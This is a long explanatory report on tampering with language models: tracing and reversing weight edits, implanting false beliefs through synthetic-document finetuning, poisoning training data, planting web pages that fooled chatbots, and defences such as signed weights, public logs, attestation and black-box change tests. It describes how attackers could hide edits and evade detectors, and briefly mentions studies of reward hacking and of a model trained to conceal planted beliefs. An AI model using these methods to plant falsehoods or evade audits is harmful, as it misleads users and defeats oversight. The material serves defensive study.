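1. The researchers make 600 practice edits with a known method, which gives them 600 altered matrices and the answer inserted into each.
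2. They put one altered matrix in its usual place in the model and feed in five meaningless new tokens, the same five every time.
3. They adjust other weights in the same layer so that the model responds with the inserted answer, and repeat this for all the practice matrices.
4. They put in a matrix the system has never seen and read the model's output.

If the matrix came from an edit that made the model answer "Yuri Gagarin", EditScope should output his name without being given the question about the moon. This works because ROME leaves the inserted answer so prominent in the matrix that a lightly retrained model can recover it.

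On matrices edited with ROME, EditScope was right 91 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the model. It did slightly worse in most cases on kinds of fact that were absent from the practice edits. The results for other editing methods varied far more:

| Editing method | Model | Inserted answer read correctly | Same, for unfamiliar kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
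| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME | Llama 3 (8B) | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral (7B) | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 (8B) | 2.8% | 0.1% |

EditScope's failure on AlphaEdit is the most worrying result. Youssef and colleagues think it fails because AlphaEdit makes the inserted answer less prominent. A careful attacker might prefer AlphaEdit anyway, since it does less damage to the model's other answers.

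EditScope also depends on practice edits, and the researchers made all of theirs on the original model. An investigator who has that model can subtract its matrix from the suspect one and see the change directly, so EditScope would add little. Without the original, the investigator would have to practise on the suspect copy or a related model, and the experiments tested neither approach.

Even when EditScope works, it recovers only the new answer. If the output is "Germany", the edit could concern anyone's birthplace, citizenship or employer. Youssef and colleagues tried to recover the kind of fact with a second classifier, which takes a compressed version of the altered matrix as input. Its accuracy across 30 possible kinds was 65 percent on GPT2-XL, 57 percent on GPT-J and 27 percent on Llama 3, compared with about 4 percent for guessing. An investigator might therefore learn that someone's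 citizenship was changed to "Germany" without learning who that person is.

Finding the name requires a reference copy of the model and a list of candidates. Besides comparing weights, Sun and colleagues tried a simpler method that compared only the probabilities each version of the model gave for its next token. This found 82 to 98 percent of the subjects when MEMIT edits were made ten at a time, and 58 to 92 percent when they were made 100 at a time. A company could therefore make some edits traceable without releasing any weights if it kept its old model available and let outsiders see these probabilities. Sun and colleagues suggest that regulators could use their method to check that an update contains only the corrections a developer has announced, though a developer can also disguise an edit to evade the method.

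### Removing an edit without the original

The second half of *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* tries to undo an edit without knowing anything about it. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix W into a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece is one column (u) multiplied by one row (vᵀ), and the number σ gives its size. The pieces run from largest to smallest. ROME adds a matrix of this same form, so a large edit should appear among the first few pieces. Youssef and colleagues delete the first k pieces and keep the rest.

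A small example shows both why this can work and what it costs. Suppose the original matrix is the identity, [[1,0],[0,1]], and the edit adds 10 in the first direction:

[[1,0],[0,1]] + [[10,0],[0,0]] = [[11,0],[0,1]]

The result is diag(11,1), whose two pieces have sizes 11 and 1. Deleting the larger piece leaves [[0,0],[0,1]]. The input (1,0) produced (1,0) in the original model and (11,0) after the edit, and it now produces (0,0). The deletion has removed both the edit and the part of the original that pointed the same way. The input (0,1) still produces (0,1).

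The method can also delete the wrong piece. If the original is diag(5,1) and a weaker edit adds 0.5 in the second direction, the result is diag(5,1.5). Deleting the larger piece then removes most of the original and leaves the edit untouched.

Real models fall between these examples. In GPT2-XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix closely matched the change ROME had made, with an average similarity of 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces.

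For each model, the researchers tested the method on 310 ROME edits and deleted up to 15 pieces. These are the results at the setting that restored the most original answers:

| Model | Pieces deleted | Original answer restored | Planted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 12 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

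After the reversal, GPT-J gave neither the original answer nor the edited one in about 18 percent of cases, as the first toy example would predict. The same thing happened in Llama 3 with the singer Doug Paisley. The original model's answer for his citizenship was Canada, and an edit changed it to Belgium. Reversing the edit removed Belgium, but the new answer, the United States, was also wrong.

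The scores are also somewhat generous, because an answer counts as restored if its first token matches the original's. Given "Tim Tebow plays", the original Llama 3 continued "for the New York Mets" and the repaired one continued "for the New York Jets", which counts as a match despite naming a different team. The researchers also chose the best number of pieces by comparing the results with the original answers, so an investigator without the original model would not know which number to choose.

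Choosing how many pieces to delete matters most for the editing methods that are hardest to trace. For AlphaEdit on GPT2-XL, the best attempt restored 81 percent of the original answers, but it required deleting 475 pieces. On Llama 3, the best attempt restored 64 percent after deleting 2,162 of the matrix's 4,096 pieces. MEMIT edits were also harder to undo than ROME edits. On Qwen2.5, the reversal method restored at most 55 percent of the original answers after a single MEMIT edit and 47 percent after 1,000 edits made together.

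Deleting a few pieces seems to do little general harm. After reversing ROME edits in Llama 3, Youssef and colleagues found that the repaired models did about as well as the edited ones on six language and knowledge tests. But the repair removes every prominent edit, including honest corrections. If a model contained both a lie about a senator and a correction that a man like Arve Hjalmar Holmen had requested, removing the lie this way could also bring back the error about him.

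Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, addressed this problem by shrinking individual numbers within the largest pieces instead of deleting the pieces whole. On GPT2-XL edited with ROME, the selective method preserved the model's answers for 74 percent of the edits that were supposed to stay, compared with 21 percent for deleting whole pieces. But the investigator must already know which edited facts to reverse, and the edits can be separated only when there are not too many.

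The same decomposition can help show whether a matrix contains an edit at all. Youssef and colleagues had the model continue each of 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages 16 times, with between 0 and 15 pieces of the matrix deleted. An unedited GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage, and an edited one gave 2.46. For Llama 3 the averages were closer, at 1.36 and 1.84. These are only averages, and the researchers set no threshold for calling a model edited and did not measure how often the test would flag an unedited model, so a website could not yet use the test to accept or reject uploads.

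In the two GPT models, the similarity between a matrix's rows can also reveal an edit. ROME shifts most rows of the edited matrix in the same direction, which makes them far more alike than the rows in any other layer. For one kind of fact in GPT2-XL, this similarity rose more than 175-fold. In Llama 3, about half the rows moved one way and half the other, and this sign of editing disappeared. A test based on row similarity may therefore work perfectly on one family of models but be useless on another.

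### Does the old fact survive?

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT suppress a fact rather than overwrite it, which would explain why reversing an edit can restore the original answer. They also argue that all such edits depend on many of the same weights.

To test this, they trained a single *mask* on 3,000 different ROME edits. A mask is a grid with one entry for each weight in the edited matrix, where a one keeps the weight and a zero deletes it. The training objective favored making the original answer more probable than the planted one, deleting few weights, and keeping the model's output close to that of the unedited model. They then applied the mask to 1,700 edits that were not in the training set.

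The mask reversed 82 percent of unseen ROME edits on GPT2-XL, 79 percent on the three-billion-weight Llama 3.2, and 68 percent on Qwen2.5, meaning that it made the original answer more probable than the planted one. Before masking, the original answer was almost never more probable in the edited models. Masks for MEMIT reversed 70 to 78 percent of its edits. The masks deleted between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the weights in one matrix. The ROME mask also reversed 77 percent of edits on GPT2-XL and 59 percent on Llama 3.2 when the edits involved kinds of fact missing from its training.

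Holmov and colleagues then traced how the edits work. At the edited layer of GPT2-XL, ROME's contribution to the planted answer was 35 times the normal contribution to a true answer. Later layers relied heavily on this signal through *attention*, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Llama 3.2, the surge in attention came many layers after the edit. The mask removed the surge in both models, while the feed-forward blocks, where ROME's inventors thought facts were stored, behaved much as they had before the edit.

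The strongest evidence that the old facts survive is the result on unseen edits. The mask cannot have memorised the answers to questions it was not trained on, so those answers must still exist somewhere in the edited model. This is less surprising than it sounds, because ROME adds a change to the old matrix and leaves every other layer alone, and Hochman and colleagues found that a model can usually load a fact by more than one route. The old answer could survive in those other routes whether or not the edit works by capturing attention.

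The claim that edits depend on this shared set of weights is weaker. When the researchers applied the mask while ROME was making an edit, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They take this as proof that edits need the masked weights. But ROME calculates its change on the assumption that every weight in the matrix counts, so deleting any tenth of them partway through might disrupt it. A random mask of the same size would have been a useful comparison, but Holmov and colleagues don't report one for this test. More than a third of the edits still succeeded despite the mask, and an attacker who knew about it could try a different layer.

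Their main measure is lenient too. It only compares the probabilities of two answers, so a reversal can count as a success even when the model's actual answer is something else. On a stricter measure, the masked model's most likely next token matched the original model's in 60 to 78 percent of unseen edits. The mask can also affect the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. On GPT2-XL, a ROME edit raised perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. On Llama 3.2 edited with MEMIT, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5.

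If suppression is the right explanation, a senator could hope to recover a true answer that an attacker had hidden. But a developer who used ROME to remove a private person's address from an open model might only have hidden it, and anyone with the weights and a suitable mask could recover it. Neither conclusion extends to AlphaEdit or MEND, which the mask experiments did not include, or to changes made by further training.

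The largest model in the three Marburg studies has about eight billion weights, far fewer than the models most people use. Most of the edits changed one short fact, such as a city or an employer, with a method the researchers had chosen. A real investigator would have to guess the method, and the edit might concern something that takes more than one word to state, such as a politician's voting record.

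### Telling a malicious edit from a correction

A detector that caught every edit would flag corrections as well as misinformation. In *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to sort edits by purpose. They assembled 1,432 examples in six groups: updated facts, misinformation, offensive statements, statements that encourage harmful behaviour, biased statements, and unedited facts. They made the edits in four models, the largest with 13 billion weights, using three methods that the Marburg group had not tested. Then they trained eight kinds of classifier on the models' activations or on their text and probabilities.

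The average F1 score over 92 tests was 0.745. Li and colleagues treat this as an error rate of about 25 percent and call it a significant risk. An operator who relied on this classifier would miss many harmful edits and flag many legitimate ones.

Much of the classifiers' success may also come from wording. For edits made by a form of fine-tuning, a classifier given only text scored between 0.75 and 0.82, depending on the model, while the best classifiers that used activations scored between 0.77 and 0.84. An insult is recognisable from its words, even without any trace of editing. The updated facts also came from a different collection than the harmful statements, so a classifier could have learned the style of each collection.

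A classifier that reads only the model can't tell a lie about a politician from a correction. Suppose an editor makes a model answer that a senator was convicted of fraud in 2019. The edit is a correction if she was convicted and defamation if she wasn't, but the change to the weights could be exactly the same. Somebody would have to check the court records to know which it is.

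## Invented documents: beliefs implanted by further training

Most of the edits in the Marburg experiments changed one short fact. An operator who wants a model to repeat a whole false story about someone can instead generate thousands of articles that treat the story as true and train the model on them. Researchers call this *synthetic document finetuning*.

Safety researchers train models on invented documents mainly to build test cases. They plant a false belief in a model and challenge auditors to find it, or they study how firmly a model can hold a belief that its earlier training contradicts. Some also hope to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. But an operator could use the same method to implant a false story about a politician, including the supporting votes, speeches and interviews that ordinary edits usually lacked in the FOE tests.

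### How researchers implant a story

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights), usually one at a time. Some were about living people. One was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down $200 million from the breakaway league LIV Golf in 2022 out of loyalty to the PGA Tour, though he actually joined LIV. Another was that the Syrian rebel commander Abu Mohammed al-Golani had reportedly died in a failed uprising in December 2024. The uprising actually succeeded, and he became the country's leader.

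The method has three steps:

1. The researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
2. A language model plans different kinds of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, then writes and revises 40,000 of them.
3. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train an adapter on the whole collection. Each invented document begins with a tag, which teaches the model to bring up the story after the tag and not in unrelated conversations.

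Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model. The false belief typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description answered direct questions almost as well as one trained on varied documents, but it applied the claim much less often to related problems.

### How deep the beliefs go

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with AlphaEdit, the editing method designed to protect a model's other knowledge, and with the most convincing of 20 system prompts. They first tested whether the model used the claim when nobody mentioned it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write that temperature into the code for a smart oven and account for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Trained and prompted models often did this, while models edited with AlphaEdit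 mostly did not. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it swaps one short answer for another and the researchers had to split each story into single-sentence edits. But someone who wanted to falsify a biography with AlphaEdit would face the same problem.

In August 2022, 59 percent of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues used prompting, model editing and further training to implant the claim that it had passed by 52 to 48. They then told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and asked it to answer according to what it actually believed. In their example conversations, the prompted and edited models gave the true result, but the trained model still reported that the amendment had passed.

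The trained model's position also did not change over four turns of counterarguments from a second model, Claude Sonnet 4. Its replies supported the result by citing high turnout in conservative rural counties, a detail from the invented story. Counterarguments had worked on Llama in the FOE tests, but they would probably not help against this kind of training.

More reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10 percent of the time. Across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

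The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief in the model's activations. They trained a classifier on 200 ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for the most absurd claims, it mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1. They trained classifiers specifically to tell true claims from false ones and tested each on a topic it had not seen. These classifiers caught most of the false claims but missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, including the claim of al-Golani's death. They also missed three of the five about slightly earlier events, a category that included Johnson's refusal.

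This is unsurprising for the later events, because the model had never learned what really happened and so knew nothing that contradicted the story. The same would apply to a false claim about a new candidate or a recent scandal. Even a successful classifier does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the classifier may partly be responding to the style of machine-written documents.

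### Claims that did not take hold

Implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge were fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Most lies about people are harder to rule out from general knowledge.

The trained models also became much less likely to repeat the false account when a simulated web search returned the true one. But a simulated search that returned the false account swayed the original model about as strongly.

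Training on documents may also change what a model says without changing its behaviour as the trainer intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (gaming the tests used in training) as compatible with good behaviour. This was meant to stop a model that learned to game tests from becoming harmful in other ways, but it did not.

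An operator might prefer to get equally firm beliefs from a prompt, which is easier to change. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever claims appeared in a special block of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs gave way under repeated challenges, unlike those implanted directly by training.

### Comparing the trained model with its original

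Although such training can make a false belief hard to dislodge, it can also leave an obvious trace. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a trained model and its original on the same 10,000 pieces of random web text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = average of (h_trained − h_original)

where h is the list of activations at the model's middle layer. Differences that depend on a particular text should largely cancel out in the average, leaving whatever the training added everywhere.

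The researchers translated δ into words by inserting it into a short prompt that makes a model repeat a word, then recording which words came out. For a model trained on false baking advice, the most likely word was "Culinary", even though the web text had nothing to do with baking. When they added δ to the trained model's activations while it answered unrelated questions, it wrote text resembling its training documents.

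They tested 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights each. Twenty contained false stories of the kind Slocum and colleagues used, and the others had different quirks, such as a secret word or a love of cats. An investigating program based on GPT-5 received the results and could also question both versions of each model. For comparison, other investigators could only chat with the two versions.

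| What the investigator had | Found the broad subject | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. Every invented document concerns the same subject, so the model can predict them better by always keeping that subject slightly active. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace, the three models they tested became worse at predicting the invented documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

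This also suggests that mixing ordinary web pages into the training data could hide the trace. When the researchers added just one page for every ten of the 40,000 invented documents, the signal weakened considerably. With equal numbers, the investigator no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. The mixing also weakened the false belief itself in a small Llama model, but much less in the other two models.

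Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe uses equal numbers of invented and ordinary documents to stop models from mentioning the invented story at odd moments. An operator who followed it for that reason would also hide much of the evidence. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, so invented articles about a senator might be very hard to find inside a routine update.

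### Better comparisons in 2026

Later methods recover more and need less access to the model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the raw scores that the model gives each possible next token before and after the further training. At each point in a set of random texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. This found more relevant words than comparing activations did at every ratio of ordinary pages to invented documents tested, including two to one.

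They also tried it on a model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about how AI systems are graded, then trained to conceal them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. The resulting list had "chocolate" near the top and included words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. An investigator who found a senator's name on such a list would know to check what the model had learned about her in training, but wouldn't know from the list what that was.

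To recover the claims themselves, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, let the trained model write freely from an empty page or a word such as "The", while exaggerating its differences from the original. They score each possible next token w as

(1 + β) log P_trained(w) − β log P_original(w)

With β set to 1, this is the same as ranking tokens by P_trained² / P_original. Suppose training raises the probability of "Kansas" from 0.2 percent to 4 percent, while "best" stays at 20 percent. Normally the trained model writes "best" five times as often as "Kansas". Under the new scoring, "Kansas" gets 0.04² / 0.002 = 0.8 and "best" gets 0.2² / 0.2 = 0.2, so "Kansas" becomes four times as likely as "best".

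In 16 of 20 combinations of model and false story, an investigating program could report at least two of the planted names, numbers or other details from the output. The method took about 17 seconds on small models, compared with 48 minutes for activation differences. The output also showed that the model that wrote the documents had kept reusing an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She appeared in the output for all five stories, once as a baking researcher and once as the chair of a drug committee. A nonexistent expert is a good clue that a story came from machine-written text, though an operator could remove her from the documents before training.

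These comparisons can also mislead. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turned activation differences into plain-language descriptions of models, each of which had a particular word that the descriptions were meant to reveal. For one model family, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions where it was not the right word. Even a correct finding may not indicate tampering, since a legitimate update after an election should also make the winner's name more prominent.

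### Planting claims from outside

Someone who doesn't control a model can still put invented documents where it will find them. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing the hot-dog page that fooled ChatGPT and Gemini. According to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026), he based his ranking on a South Dakota championship that does not exist, put himself first, and included some real journalists who had given permission. The chatbots repeated his claims within 24 hours. Futurism reported that they sometimes noted the page might be a joke until he added that it was "not satire". It also reported that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Gizmodo found that Google's summary later stopped naming him.

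Germain had an advantage because nobody else had written about the subject. There may also be nothing written about a school board candidate. His trick worked through web search, so it probably didn't change the models' weights, and the false answers could disappear once the search results changed.

A planted page may last longer if a developer collects it as training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and added malicious documents to the training text. About 250 documents were enough to poison the models at every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that those documents made up 0.00016 percent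 of the largest models' training text, and that 100 documents were generally too few.

However, Souly and colleagues taught the models to produce gibberish, which is simpler than a false belief about a person. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents to implant a belief, and those documents made up half of a short final stage of training rather than a tiny fraction of all the training data. It is therefore unknown how many web pages it would take to give a large model a lasting false belief about a councillor. The number is probably smaller for people about whom little else has been written.

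Labeling documents as false may do little to stop a model from believing them. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every invented document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models still came to believe all but the most absurd claims. Citing real institutions instead of invented ones also made no difference. A developer who wants to keep satire and smears out of a model's beliefs may have to remove the pages that contain them before training.

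An operator's edit log would not catch planted pages, because the operator has not decided to change anything about the person. If the model finds a planted claim through search, there may be no change to the model to record. If it learns the claim in training, the developer might truthfully log that it trained the model on a large collection of web pages from a certain month. If the log also listed every page, someone who already suspected a particular website could check whether it was included, but the log would not show which pages were false. A dishonest operator could exploit this by publishing false articles on unrelated websites and then collecting them along with everything else.

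### Who has a reference copy

A reference copy of an earlier version of a model can show when a false answer first appeared. If the earlier version answers correctly and the later one repeats a detailed false story, something changed between them. If both repeat it, the story may have been in the original training text, and comparing the two versions would not show that anything had been planted.

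Without an earlier version, investigators have to rely on weaker methods. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted claim. But this probably worked because the invented documents were full of words expressing surprise, and a careful author could leave those words out.

The reference copy can be older than the version immediately before the change. Minder and colleagues repeated some of their tests using the raw model, before its developer trained it to chat, as the reference, and the investigator did about as well. Developers of open models often publish both versions, so anyone who suspects that a republished copy of Llama or Qwen has been altered can usually make the comparison.

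Outsiders can rarely compare two versions of a closed model. They do not have the weights, and the operator may withdraw the old version when it releases a new one. The methods from 2026 need only output probabilities, but Brzozowski and colleagues' method needs them for both versions, and it fails if the operator reveals them for only the few most likely tokens. Senator Blackburn could hire someone to compare two published versions of Gemma, but to do the same for Gemini, she would need Google to keep the earlier version and give an outsider access to both.

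## Signed weights and public logs: recording edits as they are made

Google could let others check later whether Gemini had changed, without giving anyone the model today. With each release, Google could publish a short string calculated from the weights. An auditor or court that later gained access to the files could recalculate the string to check whether Google had handed over the right version. An edit log could then record why Google had changed the weights between versions. Engineers already use most of the parts for such a log to protect websites and ordinary software.

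### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters. Its hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Changing one weight among billions likewise gives a model file an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Anyone who compared the hashes of PoisonGPT and EleutherAI's original model would have seen that the files differed, even if they never thought to ask about the moon landing.

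Hashing is also quick. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took about one second for the Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights and 32 minutes for the one with 405 billion, on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

An attacker who swaps a model may also be able to swap the hash published beside it. A *digital signature* ties the hash to its publisher, who creates the signature with a secret private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the hash.

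Few publishers sign their models. Hugging Face lets them sign uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2 percent of its models are signed this way. With Sigstore, a service for signing software, publishers don't have to guard a key for years. A publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and creates a pair of keys for a single use. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the account and typically expires after ten minutes. The publisher then signs the hash and submits the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

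In April 2025, Google released the first stable version of a library for signing AI models, together with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer (Google, 2025). OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation that hosts the project, also credits contributors at Meta, IBM and Microsoft, but these companies don't necessarily sign their own models.

Meiklejohn and colleagues, who include one of the library's lead developers, acknowledge that users cannot learn from a signature what a model does or how its publisher made it. Google therefore overstated the benefit when it wrote that, if the training infrastructure is trustworthy, signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". Mithril Security could have validly signed PoisonGPT as "EleuterAI", and users would still have had to notice that the name lacked the "h" in "EleutherAI".

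C2PA, an industry coalition known for labels that record the origin of photos and videos, has a similar method. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes credentials for models, training data and outputs, and covers fine-tuning and new versions. A credential is a signed set of statements about a file, so a developer could use one to state that the latest training corrected someone's biography. But C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity, so a valid credential can contain a false explanation. The tools for models also seem less developed than those for photos. The docs.rs page for *c2pa_ml*, a software library for model credentials, notes that the core specification has no dedicated way to embed a credential in a model file.

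Sharif proposes a wider set of signed records that would cover training data, weights, deployment and even individual answers. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and it is not itself a standard.

### A log that exposes changes to its own past

A signature alone doesn't stop an operator from rewriting its history. If Google wanted to replace a signed note from March, it could sign a different one and delete the original. A public log built on a *hash tree*, also called a Merkle tree, would expose this. The log hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, remains.

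Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so suppose that a hash is a number from 0 to 99. To combine two hashes a and b, the log calculates 3a + 7b and keeps the last two digits. The log has four entries, and an operator later rewrites the second to hide who ordered an edit:

| Step | Original log | After rewriting entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the four entries | 12, 47, 85, 31 | 12, **20**, 85, 31 |
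| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 36 + 329 = 365, so 65 | 36 + 140 = 176, so **76** |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | 255 + 217 = 472, so 72 | 72 |
| Root | 195 + 504 = 699, so 99 | 228 + 504 = 732, so **32** |

Anyone who wrote down the old root, 99, can see that the operator has altered the log, even without a copy of the entries. With this toy rule, an operator could easily find a false entry that still gives 99, but with SHA-256 it could not.

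The tree also lets an outsider check a single entry quickly. To confirm that entry 3 is in the log, the outsider hashes it to get 85 and asks for two other numbers, 31 and 65. Combining 85 with 31 gives 72, and combining 65 with 72 gives the published root, 99. Checking an entry in a log of a million would require only about 20 such numbers.

A similar check shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. When the log had two entries, its root was 65. The operator can supply 72 for the two new entries, and anyone can confirm that 65 and 72 give 99. If the operator had since rewritten entry 2, the calculation would no longer start from 65.

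An operator could still show one log to a regulator and another to everyone else, so outsiders need to compare the roots they have received. Web security already works this way. After hackers broke into the Dutch certificate company DigiNotar in 2011, engineers created public logs of the certificates that prove a website's identity. As Meiklejohn and colleagues explain, these logs can't stop a company from issuing a false certificate, but they let the website's owner find it and hold the company responsible. The owner has to keep checking the logs to do so, just as a model publisher would have to keep checking for entries made from a stolen account.

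### Proving which model answers

A chatbot's users don't see the model files, and an operator could sign one model while running another. *Attestation* uses hardware to address this. Some processors can run software in an *enclave*, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software inside it and signs a report containing the hash. A user's device can check the signature and connect only if the hash is the expected one.

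The report covers only what the enclave contains when it starts, whereas the weights arrive from a disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, gives this account of how its own product, Modelwrap, solves the problem:

1. Modelwrap downloads a fixed version of the model, splits it into blocks of four kilobytes, and builds a hash tree over them. The root takes up only 32 bytes.
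2. Tinfoil puts the root in the enclave's start-up settings, which the signed report covers.
3. Each time the software reads a block from the disk, the operating system hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the software receives an error instead of the block.

In Tinfoil's tests, these checks made loading a model from a fast disk take about 80 percent longer but did not slow its answers. Tinfoil has published the software, so anyone can rebuild the package for an open model and compare its root with the one in the attestation report. Although outsiders can't rebuild a secret model, they can check whether its root has changed since last week. Google could use such a scheme to show that Gemini's weights had not changed between two dates.

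The disk checks stop once the weights are in the graphics card's memory, and users then depend on the enclave and the software inside it. Tinfoil's *Simple Attestation Architecture* explains that the report shows the hardware is genuine and identifies the code, which readers can inspect if the operator has published it. They could then look for a step that alters activations. But an operator that loaded its system prompt from an outside database after start-up could change the prompt without changing the report, unless it protected the prompt like the weights. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that the operator, which has physical access to the machine, can't use it to break the enclave.

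Cryptographers have designed proofs that need no special hardware, but these proofs are still slow. One such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

### Testing a model from outside

If an operator offers neither signatures nor attestation, outsiders can compare its model's answers with those of a reference copy, or with the model's own earlier answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested whether two sets of continuations of short Wikipedia passages differed more than chance would explain. With about ten answers to each of 25 passages, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4 percent of the time. It could also detect that Llama 3 had been trained further on computer code, although the passages had nothing to do with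 code. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had released. The test did not show why, but storing the weights less precisely to save money is a likelier reason than tampering.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, used ordinary questions that a dishonest provider would find hard to recognise as a test. For each of 100 questions, they took one answer from the provider and 100 from their own copy of the model, then ranked the provider's answer among the others by how improbable its words were according to their copy. If both models are the same, the provider's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so ranks that cluster at one end across the questions show that the models differ. Unlike the DiFR method of Karvonen and colleagues, this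 test doesn't require the provider's random seed.

Other tests need no copy of the weights. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent models the single letter "x", recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and compared the averages over time. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, but fewer than a quarter of the services they surveyed provide these probabilities.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, such ties are very fragile. If one token's raw score exceeds the other's by d, the software picks it with probability

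1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature. With a perfect tie, each token appears half the time. Suppose an edit raises one score by just 0.05. At an ordinary temperature of 1, its token would appear 51 percent of the time, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it would appear 99.3 percent of the time.

The researchers give the model each of five such prompts three times. An unchanged model's three answers to a prompt would all agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

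Two other methods test a model with prompts that its owner has designed, using full access to the weights, so that even a slight change to the model alters its outputs. They have very high detection rates, but they mainly protect a developer from a dishonest hosting company. A user who suspects the developer would have to rely on the developer's own prompts.

| Test | What the tester needs | Result |
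|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a reference copy | Caught a median of 77.4% of altered models |
| Zhu and colleagues | A local reference copy | Average detection rate of 86–90% for hidden jailbreak prompts, 39–64% for strong compression and 5–13% for mild compression |
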